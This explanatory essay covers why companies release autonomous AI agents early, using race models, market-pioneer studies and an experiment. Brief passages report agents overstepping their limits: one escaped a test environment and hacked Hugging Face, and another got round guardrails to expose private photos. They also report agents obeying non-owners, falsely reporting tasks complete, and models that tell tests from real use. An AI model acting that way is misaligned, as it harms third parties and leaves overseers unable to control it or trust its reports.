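# Why autonomous AI systems are released early, and what restrains it

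## What counts as releasing an autonomous AI system early?

An autonomous AI system, or agent, pursues a task over many steps, using tools and accounts, without a person approving each step. Companies have brought such systems to market quickly since 2024, often before anyone could say how the systems would behave in daily use. Whether a particular release came too early is hard to settle, because a release can only be early relative to some reference point.

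Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can carry out a task itself. Someone who asks a chatbot for a better mobile phone contract gets a comparison to read and has to make any switch themselves. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, say an agent given the same request could fetch the offers from a price-comparison site, pick one, authorise the switch, cancel the old contract and arrange payment of the cancellation fee from the customer's bank account. Meta's Muse, launched in the United States in September 2026, is such an agent. According to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*, users can connect it to email, calendar, payment, health and shopping apps, and it can then send messages, book travel or sell a car on their behalf. It runs in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user puts the phone away.

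A chatbot and an agent may share the same underlying model. The agent adds software around the model, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call scaffolding in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This code gives the model a memory, a web browser or a whole computer, and lets it plan and act in turns.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades it by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied this scale to 30 widely used agents. Chat assistants were mostly at the lower levels, while browser agents, which click through websites by themselves, were at the top. Two of the browser agents gave the user no way to step in once a task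 had begun. Chatbots and agents are hard to separate, since the same chat window may answer a trivia question and then take action on the web at the next request.

### The forms a release can take

Public release means making a system available to anyone, as a paid service, a free product or downloadable files. Developers also have several narrower options. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. Agents need a slightly different division because one party may write the agent software while another supplies the model.

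| Form of release | Who can use the system | Can the developer withdraw it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff of the company that built it | Yes | Agents under test at OpenAI |
| Gated access | A vetted group only | Yes | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Staged release | A small group, then wider ones, with time to observe between steps | Yes, while the system stays on the developer's servers | Claude Duet |
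| Public service | Anyone who signs up | Yes, though customers may depend on it by then | Muse |
| Open source agent software | Anyone who downloads the code and connects a model | No, though a company that hosts the model can cut off access | OpenClaw |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | No | DeepSeek R1 |

Whether a developer can take a system back depends mostly on whose computers it runs on. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers on a hosted service, where the developer can update or shut down every copy if a problem appears. Anthropic took roughly this route with Claude Duet, a personal agent. According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, the company opened it to paying American subscribers through a waitlist in October 2026.

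Open weights are trained model parameters that a developer has published and cannot recall. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. The developer also cannot make people install a fix. Open source agent software can be partly controlled after release. One example is OpenClaw, which connects a model of the user's choice to messaging, memory and other tools. Nobody can recall the code, but an agent that relies on a hosted model stops working if the host refuses to serve it.

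A developer can release the same model in two forms at once. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards that pass riskier requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. So it makes more sense to ask whether a product was released early to a particular audience than whether a model was released early.

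An autonomous AI system can harm people outside the company before the company releases it. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment while pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, as Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### Why autonomy raises the stakes of timing

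A chatbot's mistake usually does damage only if a person acts on it, for example by running faulty code or sending the wrong letter. An agent can do the damage directly, as Staufer and colleagues observe, and people have fewer chances to intervene.

Evidence on the obvious remedy, having the agent ask before each action, is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about the company's coding agent, reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time if they had already seen fifty or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began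 having the checker, instead of the user, review requests by default.

The study could err in either direction. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but the files at risk were not their own, which may have made them less careful. The gap is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much. Step-by-step approval seems to have given less protection than it appeared to, and protection now depends on software that the developer has to get right in advance. Claude Code was also already a public product. A developer can release more autonomy by changing a default, without releasing a new system.

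An agent's errors can affect people who never chose to use it. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for comment, and the assistant sends it beyond the in-house team. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested such situations in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents email accounts, file storage and command-line access, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, sometimes as attackers. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. One agent, in a dispute over keeping a secret, disabled its own email program without reliably checking that the secret was gone. Several agents reported a task as complete when it was not. The study establishes that a live setting with other people can produce such failures. It gives little idea of how often they happen, because the researchers were looking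 for failures and needed only one instance of each.

An external harm is the part of a harm that falls on people other than the developer and that the developer does not pay for. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A buyer who worries about the brakes will pay less for the car, which gives the manufacturer a reason to fix them. The same fault can hurt pedestrians, but they are not customers and cannot put that pressure on the manufacturer. Liability law and regulation provide some of the missing incentive. Askell and colleagues argue that even pressure from buyers works badly for AI, because customers can seldom judge how safe a complex system is.

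Waiting is not a simple answer because pre-release testing, which checks for dangerous abilities and behaviour before public release, only partly shows what an agent will do in the open. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on such tests do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in real conditions. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may escape notice. Another month of the same tests therefore adds less certainty than one might hope. Some information emerges only when people outside the developer start using the system, which makes staged release attractive but also makes it hard to judge beforehand whether a release is early.

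### Early against what?

The most modest standard is the developer's own test plan. By this standard, a release is early if the company cuts short its planned checks or ships a system that doesn't meet its own requirements. Insiders can check this against the plan, but outsiders mostly can't. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of their 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. A company can also meet its own requirements by setting them low.

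Even if a system does well in its developer's tests, its release can come too early for the people who must defend themselves against it. Websites need a way to recognise agents and rules for dealing with them, and software maintainers need time to repair flaws that a capable model could find. In the same index, only seven of the 30 agents had published stable technical identifiers that a website could check, and six presented themselves to websites as ordinary browser traffic.

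The most demanding standard is what would be best for everyone. A release is early by this standard if it happens before a decision-maker who weighed all its good and bad effects, including those on outsiders, would release the system. "Early release" without further qualification has this meaning here.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has such figures for a real agent. Suppose one more month of testing would cost the developer $2 million in profit and users $1 million in forgone benefits, but would prevent $5 million of expected harm. Suppose too that only $1 million of that harm would fall on the developer, through refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation. The developer would lose $2 million by waiting and save only $1 million, so it releases now. Someone who counts everything compares $3 million with $5 million, and waits. They disagree because the developer leaves out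 the $4 million of harm that falls on others. If the total harm were $2 million instead, releasing now would be better even on the full count, so the definition is not biased towards caution.

Muse shows that different standards can give different answers about whether a release was early. Meta held the product back in April 2026 to make it more secure, and launched it on 8 September after deciding that it could "hit the minimum bar", in the words of Vishal Shah, the vice-president in charge. The bar covered safety, security, privacy and model performance, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. The release was therefore on time by Meta's own standard, but that same week Meta employees were still reporting faults. In one case, the agent was asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and it got round its guardrails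 and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos.

Amazon was not ready, or at least not willing, to accept Muse. Before the month was out it had blocked the agent from its shop, complaining that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and put customers' information at risk (Engadget, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*). Meta maintains that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon's complaint is not impartial either, because the company has its own AI shopping tools and a motive to keep a rival out (Digital Trends, *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*). Still, Amazon said that Meta had never asked permission, and the two companies were negotiating terms after the launch that they could have negotiated before it.

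It is unclear whether the launch was early for society as a whole. Muse topped Apple's American chart of free apps within a week, and one Meta employee, pleased with its travel arrangements, called it "the third participant" on a honeymoon. But downloads reflect what users expect to gain, not the effects on shops, people who receive stray messages, or people who appear in others' photographs. The public evidence is not enough to weigh users' gains against the effects on everyone else, and Meta probably couldn't do so either.

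External harm explains why a developer might care too little about waiting, but not why it would hurry. A common explanation for the hurry is first-mover advantage, the extra market share, data or standing that goes to whoever releases first. Askell and colleagues say this advantage can arise because customers find it hard to switch and because an early entrant can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. They add that the advantage may be weak or absent. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its reception, and some studies find that later entrants often do better. The personal agents of 2026 don't settle the question. OpenAI launched its rival, Dots, in the same month as Meta's Muse, and Anthropic followed in October, so Meta's lead lasted weeks. It is unclear whether the users Meta gained in those weeks will stay.

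A norm of restraint works against early release. It is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, that a developer will delay, limit or forgo a release. Askell and colleagues count the willingness to delay or abandon a system as part of responsible development. Meta's postponement in April was one company's decision, and it would reflect a norm only if rivals expected the same of Meta and of one another. Half of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index came with a reference to a safety framework, a company's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of AI capability. A framework binds at most the company that wrote it. Restraint becomes a norm when competitors also hold back and think worse of a company that doesn't.

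## Why can competition make early release pay even when everyone loses?

A developer that would keep testing its system if it had no competitors may release it immediately when it has a rival. It may do this even if it knows that the rival will release too and that both will earn less than if they had waited. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model of this decision that is simple enough to work through by hand.

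The model has two periods. A developer can release its system in the first period, or spend that period testing and decide about release in the second. The system is either safe or unsafe, and at the start nobody knows which. A safe system earns its developer one unit of money in each period it is on the market. An unsafe system causes a disaster as soon as it is released. The developer then pays damages and withdraws the system, so the harm happens only once. Tests never identify a safe system as unsafe, but they can fail to detect an unsafe one.

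| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a system is unsafe | 0.2 |
| L | Damages the developer pays for releasing an unsafe system | 5 |
| D | Total harm to society from that release | 10 |
| C | Benefit to consumers from a safe system, per period | 1 |
| β | Share of unsafe systems that tests catch | 0.9, later 1 |
| δ | Weight of the second period relative to the first | 1 |
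| ρ | Correlation between the risks of two developers' systems | 0.5 |
| k | Market share that a first mover keeps once a rival arrives | 0.9, later 0.7 |

The values are illustrative.

### One developer with no rival

If a lone developer releases at once, it has four chances in five of earning two periods' profit and one chance in five of paying damages:

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6

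If it tests first, it gives up the first period's profit. In the second period it releases unless the tests have found a problem, and it pays damages only if the system is unsafe and the tests missed it:

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L] = 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.7

In the first period alone, early release brings the developer 0.8 in expected profit and costs it 1.0 in expected damages, a loss of 0.2. The developer also learns for certain whether its system is safe, while tests would have left some doubt. That extra knowledge is worth only 0.1 here, less than the loss, so the developer waits.

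The result depends heavily on the damages, L. If L were less than about 4.4, the same developer would release immediately even without a competitor. Competition is therefore not needed to explain early release by a company that expects to pay for little of the harm it causes. It matters when the developer would otherwise have waited.

### Two developers

Now there is a second developer with the same prospects as the first, and both have perfect tests (β = 1). A developer learns nothing from release that it wouldn't learn from a period of testing, so learning is no longer a reason to release early. If the correlation between the two systems' safety is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), there is a 72% chance that both are safe, a 12% chance that both are unsafe, and an 8% chance each way that only one is safe.

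Developers that release in the same period split the market equally. If one releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other releases. In this example, k is 90%. The first figure in each cell is A's expected profit and the second is B's.

| k = 0.9 | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.152, 0.528 |
| **A releases at once** | 0.528, 0.152 | 0.34, 0.34 |

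The figures follow from the paper's payoff formulas. When both developers wait, each expects half the market if both systems pass (0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36) and all of it if only its own does (0.08), for a total of 0.44. If only one releases early, it gets a full period's profit and then 90% of the market, or all of it if the rival's system fails its tests, but it carries the whole risk of damages, so it expects 0.72 × 1.9 + 0.08 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.528. The developer that waits gets the remaining 10% of the market, or all of it if only its own system is safe, so it expects 0.72 × 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.152. When both release early, each serves half the customers and pays half the damages, so each expects 0.34.

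A does better by releasing whether B waits (0.528 against 0.44) or releases (0.34 against 0.152). B faces the same choice, so both release, and each ends up with 0.10 less than if both had waited. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals release sooner than they would if they could agree to wait. Both would gain from such an agreement, but either could gain another 0.088 by breaking it, so a promise without a penalty would do little to restrain them.

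A smaller first-mover advantage changes the problem. Let the first mover keep 70%.

| k = 0.7 | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.296, 0.384 |
| **A releases at once** | 0.384, 0.296 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Here A does better by doing whatever B does. If B waits, A does better by waiting (0.44 against 0.384). If B releases, A does better by releasing (0.34 against 0.296). Both waiting and both releasing are stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. Which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. A credible rumour about a rival's launch date could be enough to start it. People do seem to respond to this kind of pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were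 behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

At 70%, two developers who could convince each other that they would wait would have no reason to release early. At 90%, each would still have a reason to, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement.

With perfect tests, releasing early costs a developer λL − (1 − λ), which is 0.2 here. Releasing before the rival gains it δ(k − ½) times the probability that both systems are safe. If that gain exceeds the cost, both developers release early. If it is less than half the cost, both wait. In between, either outcome is possible. With the numbers above, both wait if the first mover's share is below about 64%, and both release early if it is above about 78%. The lower threshold is half the cost because two developers who release early together are assumed to split the customers and therefore the damages, so a rival's early release halves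 the cost of one's own.

Similar technology makes a race more likely. A developer has a reason to release before a rival only if that rival will have a working product to sell, and when both systems rest on the same methods, one being safe makes it more likely that the other is too. The effect is modest in this example, where moving from unrelated risks to identical ones lowers the share at which rushing becomes unavoidable from 81% to 75%.

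Some of the model's simplifications are severe. It treats systems as either safe or unsafe, assumes that any disaster arrives in the first period of sales, and has developers divide the market without cutting prices. When Choi and colleagues let competition reduce profits, early release became less attractive to each developer, but the two developers' joint interest in it fell faster. In one of the two cases they examined, this widened the range of conditions under which both release early even though they would earn more by waiting. In the other, it narrowed the range in which fear of missing out can start a race. Leaving out price cuts therefore does not bias the result in one direction.

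### When both developers hold back

Competition can also produce the opposite failure. Suppose the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is (ρ = 1), and the tests catch only 85% of unsafe systems. Each developer can then learn about the safety of its own system by watching the other's release, without releasing its own. Suppose also that the first mover keeps only 55% of the market and the other values stay the same.

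| ρ = 1, β = 0.85, k = 0.55 | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.36, 0.24 |
| **A releases at once** | 0.24, 0.36 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Each developer does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases. Yet each would earn 0.30 if both released, because they would learn for certain from the market what their tests might miss. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

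"Insufficient" here refers to the developers' joint profit, not necessarily to the public interest. With a consumer benefit of 1, society also gains from release in this example as long as the harm from a disaster is below about 11. Above that, the developers' reluctance to go first benefits everyone else.

Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, developers go from racing to waiting too long as risk rises, and then reach a point where none would release early even if it could coordinate with its rival. In the version they analyse most fully, damages equal one period's profit, and early release stops once the chance of an unsafe system passes about 73%. Races therefore occur over moderately dangerous systems. This is reassuring about the most dangerous systems only if their developers know how dangerous they are and expect to pay for the damage. As tests improve,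 racing can become more likely before it becomes less likely, and fear of missing out can start a race even where one would otherwise expect too much waiting.

### How much of the harm should the developer pay for?

In the worked example damages were fixed at 5. For a single developer, Choi and colleagues show that private and social timing coincide when

L = D / (1 + C)

Society's payoff from each choice has the same form as the developer's, except that a safe system is worth 1 + C instead of 1, and a disaster costs D instead of L. If damages are set so that L = D/(1 + C), society's payoff from every choice is (1 + C) times the developer's, so the same choice is best for both. With D at 10 and C at 1, the right level of damages is 5. Society then gets 1.2 from immediate release and 1.4 from waiting, twice the developer's 0.6 and 0.7.

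If damages are set at 3 instead, the developer expects 1.0 from releasing immediately and 0.74 from waiting, so it releases immediately, although society would have been better off if it had run the tests first.

Damages can also be too high. Suppose the harm to society were only 6. Society would then gain more from immediate release (2.0) than from waiting (1.48). But if a court made the developer pay the full 6, the developer would wait, because it would expect 0.4 from release and 0.68 from testing. It would be paying for all of the harm while collecting only half of the benefit. In this model, then, making AI companies pay for all the damage they do would make them too cautious about products that are good for their users. In practice, the larger worry is that damages will be too low, because no company can pay more than it is worth, and for a real catastrophe the D in the formula could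 be far greater than that.

Setting damages at the correct level does not stop a race. The two developers in the 90% table faced the correct damages of 5 and still rushed, so society got 1.36 instead of the 1.76 it would have got if they had waited. Damages above about 6.9 would have made each developer wait, whatever the other did. If tests are perfect, raising damages this far does no harm, because no unsafe system passes them in the second period. Real tests are imperfect, so the higher damages would also keep some worthwhile systems off the market.

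Choi and colleagues prefer to address the causes of the race. They suggest public support for open-weight models, to reduce the first mover's advantage, and wider access to computing power and data for academic researchers, so that systems become less alike. Where these measures fall short, they see a case for direct regulation based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act.

The open-weights suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own model, in which a developer can withdraw an unsafe system. A developer cannot withdraw open weights, so the harm continues into the second period and the lone developer's payoff from immediate release drops from 0.6 to −0.4. Open weights may well weaken the market leader, but each such release gives up the ability to withdraw the system, which is what made early release tolerable.

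### More rivals, and disasters that hit everyone

So far, the developer whose system fails has borne the harm. Much of the writing on AI races instead concerns harm that would fall on all the competitors, whoever caused it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began this line of work.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Teams also differ from ordinary businesses in how much they mind losing, which is measured by their "enmity", e. A team with e = 0 does not care who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

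If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), or full safety where that figure exceeds 1. When µ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity cuts those risks to zero and 60%. With e back at 1, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% if they learn their capabilities, whether only their own or each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak takes more chances, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The safest of these cases is the one where no team knows any capabilities, and companies that publish how their models score against competitors' are far from it.

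Later models changed who suffers when precautions fail. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players who skip safety procedures move faster and save money but risk a setback that affects only them. That risk discourages them from cutting corners. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the harder case, in which firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do, and a catastrophe would ruin everyone.

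Each firm in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. The usual assumption in competition policy that more firms are better for the public fails in this setting, and the model gives some support to mergers or to a cautious, publicly funded developer.

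Their most striking result is that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Invented numbers make the logic easier to see. Say there are five firms, the winner's prize is 20, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 100. Even the winner can expect to lose by it, since 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. A firm with one chance in five of winning expects −16.8. But a firm that stays out expects −20, because the other four carry on without it. It joins. (The sum leaves out any extra danger from the fifth firm's own entry, which would weaken the case for joining but need not reverse it.)

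This is one explanation for why some executives warn that AI could be catastrophic and still build it. They may sincerely believe both that the danger is real and that they should keep building. It also fits their calls for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm removes the competitive pressure on each. But the explanation is hard to test, because a company that wanted rules mainly to burden smaller competitors would say the same things.

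In this model, if one firm credibly promises to spend more on safety and move more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, since they have less to keep up with. In Choi and colleagues' model, the effect of a promise depends on how much the first mover keeps, as the two tables show. Where it keeps 70%, A's binding promise to wait makes waiting the best choice for B too. Where it keeps 90%, the same promise gives B a profit of 0.528 and A only 0.152. The models probably differ partly because firms that can slow down by degrees have more room for mutual restraint than firms choosing between this period and the next.

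In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger catastrophe does not deter any player from moving first. The same risk appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival do so.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful answer in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and the two answers can be reconciled. They model two countries, each of which either develops AGI at a steady pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c. Suppose, again with invented values, that winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone wins three times in four. If both stay steady, each expects 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 − c, so it accelerates if c is 1, when it expects 7, but stays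 steady if c is 3, when it would expect only 5.

If the other country has already accelerated, matching it brings 6 − c and staying steady brings 4 − c. Both payoffs include the same loss, so the country accelerates however large c is. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore deter a country from accelerating first, but not from following. Small and large values of c produce the same patterns as the 90% and 70% tables. When c is small, acceleration is always tempting, and when c is large, both steady development and all-out racing are stable.

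Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game, in which the countries choose each round until one of them reaches AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if steady work brings large benefits in the meantime and any one round is unlikely to be the last, because a country that abandons restraint would then face many rounds of retaliation. Commercial agents resemble this version more closely than the one-off game. Companies release new products several times a year, and one that jumps ahead can expect its rivals to do the same within months. The threat works only if rivals can tell that a company has cut its testing short, and the sparse safety disclosures in Staufer and colleagues' index suggest that they often can't.

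*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the gains from winning may be smaller than the racers think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the prize is small, the incentive to release early disappears in all of these models.

### Does being first pay?

For product releases, the prize is the share that a first mover keeps. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to think this share is large for AI. Early users supply prompts and corrections that improve the system, and a better system attracts more users. A company with a strong internal model can use it to build the next one faster. A personal agent learns its owner's habits, and the owner would lose that personalization by switching. They concede that the benefit from user data may be weak where rivals can get similar data or where extra data soon stops helping.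 They explain why k might be high but do not measure it.

Business history suggests that being first to market often brings no lasting advantage. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used newspapers, magazines and books from the time each product appeared to identify which firm had sold it first. The pioneers included MITS, which sold the first personal computer, and the maker of Trommer's Red Letter, the first light beer, which came out 14 years before Miller Lite. Across 36 product categories, 47% of the pioneers had failed. The pioneers' average market share, counting failures as zero, was 10%, and only 11% of them still led their market. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer had led for five years.

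Earlier studies had put pioneers' market share at around 30%, but they relied on databases that left out failed companies and let the remaining ones describe themselves. In the largest database, 52% of firms claimed to be among the pioneers. As Golder and Tellis observe, a firm that comes to dominate a market easily acquires a reputation for having started it. Removing the failures from their own sample raises the pioneers' average share from 10% to 19%, so the omission of failed companies explains a good part of the gap between their estimate and the earlier ones.

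One critic, Rooney, told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that Golder and Tellis's 47% failure rate was too high because many start-ups disappear by selling themselves at a profit. This is a fair point about founders, because Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as failed when sales under its original brand ended, and an owner can profit greatly from a brand that later disappears. A founder who hopes to sell the company may therefore have good reason to release early even if the product will not last. The objection gives less support to the idea that going first secures a market.

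The same study found that firms leading the market during its early growth did much better. They had a failure rate of 8% and an average market share of 28%, and more than half of them were still leading. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer. AI companies do not have 13 years, but the finding is still relevant because executives tend to confuse being the very first to sell with being among the leaders when a market takes off, and only the second seems reliably valuable.

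Later work suggests when a pioneer's lead will hold. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) finds that pioneers outsell later entrants in many markets, but that a late entrant with a real innovation can grow faster than the pioneer, win more repeat purchases and slow the pioneer's growth. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers do worse where customers care most about quality and where later entrants can use better technology. Both conditions fit AI agents well. The underlying models improve within months, and a user who depends on an agent to book flights or repair code will notice if another one does it better. But personal agents can learn about their users, which few of the older products could do. If that makes agents hard to leave, the history of products such as video recorders and light beer will be a poor guide to whether pioneers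 keep their lead.

A 1986 study of brand shares, which Golder and Tellis criticise as biased towards pioneers, found that the second firm to enter a market won 71% as much market share as the first. In a market with only two firms, the pioneer would therefore keep about 58%. That is below the 64% boundary in the worked example, so both developers would wait. But the boundary falls when developers have less to lose from a disaster. If the damages, L, drop from 5 to 4.2, a lone developer with perfect tests would still wait, though only just, while two developers facing a 58% first-mover share would both rush.

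Developers can also release early because they overestimate the prize. They choose a release date before anyone can observe k, so they act on what they believe it to be. An executive who expects the first mover to keep 90% of the market will release at once, even if the true figure is 58%.

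## How much do fear of falling behind, credit and excitement matter?

In most economic models of AI races, developers choose whichever option they expect to pay more. The people who run AI companies also worry about rivals, want recognition from other scientists and enjoy seeing something difficult work. Any of these motives could lead to early release even where being first earns little money. They are hard to measure inside companies, because a company that releases early out of pride usually expects to profit as well. Much of the better evidence comes from outside companies.

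### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

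Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. But it risked a setback at the end, which would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always chose it.

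In theory, that maximum risk matters a great deal. In a nine-round game, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe has a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. That single move wins the whole prize, and even with a maximum risk of 90% it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

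Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to help explain how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. So players responded somewhat to risk, but raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, even though it cuts the expected earnings of two reckless players by three-quarters.

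The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis the researchers did after their predictions failed. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern is that players followed their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title implies. In the fullest version of the analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but mainly after rounds when both players had chosen Safe. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about 5% of the time (p = 0.048), and the result is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out how each player opened the game (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates point the other way, and players who were ahead were more inclined to choose Unsafe again.

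Even the response to the rival's last move looks less certain in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance. That analysis gives each pair its own baseline, which helps to distinguish players who react to a rival from pairs in which both players are reckless. A rival's Unsafe move then raises the odds by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

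To interpret the pattern, the researchers simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the most successful strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy. Two players who open with the same move and then copy each other repeat that move for the whole game, whether it is Safe or Unsafe. If companies behave at all like this, the first company's choice has a large effect on what the others do.

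The experiment cannot show how much competition adds to recklessness, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group played alone. It also cannot separate fear from calculation. A player who finishes second gets no prize, and Unsafe is the only move that gets ahead of a rival who plays Safe, so a calm person might choose it too. AI developers may also behave differently from the players, who had only a few pounds at stake, answered to no colleagues, customers or regulators, and could not hurt anyone outside the game. The results still give some reason to doubt that heavier penalties on the risk-taker will slow a race by themselves. A developer choosing a launch date knows far more about what its rival has just released than about its own chance of a disaster.

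### Credit for being first

Scientists compete hard to make discoveries that are unlikely to make them rich. The first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and those who were about to make it get little or none. Philosophers and sociologists call this the priority rule. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that science advances largely because of its reward system, and that this system gives great weight to originality and priority. *Merton's sociology of science* (2009) recounts that he also blamed the system for recurring priority disputes, fraud and plagiarism.

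Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the rule, arguing that it steers researchers towards the mix of projects that benefits society most. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same fact, so it makes sense to give little credit for one and let researchers who are unlikely to be first try something else. The argument covers which projects scientists take up, but not how carefully they finish them once they know that somebody else is close to the same result.

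Losing a race hurts scientists less than the rule suggests. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) studied biologists who lost a race to publish the structure of a protein. The winners got more attention, but the losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. A scientist who expects to lose everything will therefore rush more than the real penalty justifies, as will an executive who overestimates the first mover's share of a market.

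Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how this rivalry affects the quality of research. Structural biologists deposit the protein shapes they discover in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into a quality index. They also estimated each protein's potential, meaning the number of citations predictable from facts known before the project began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

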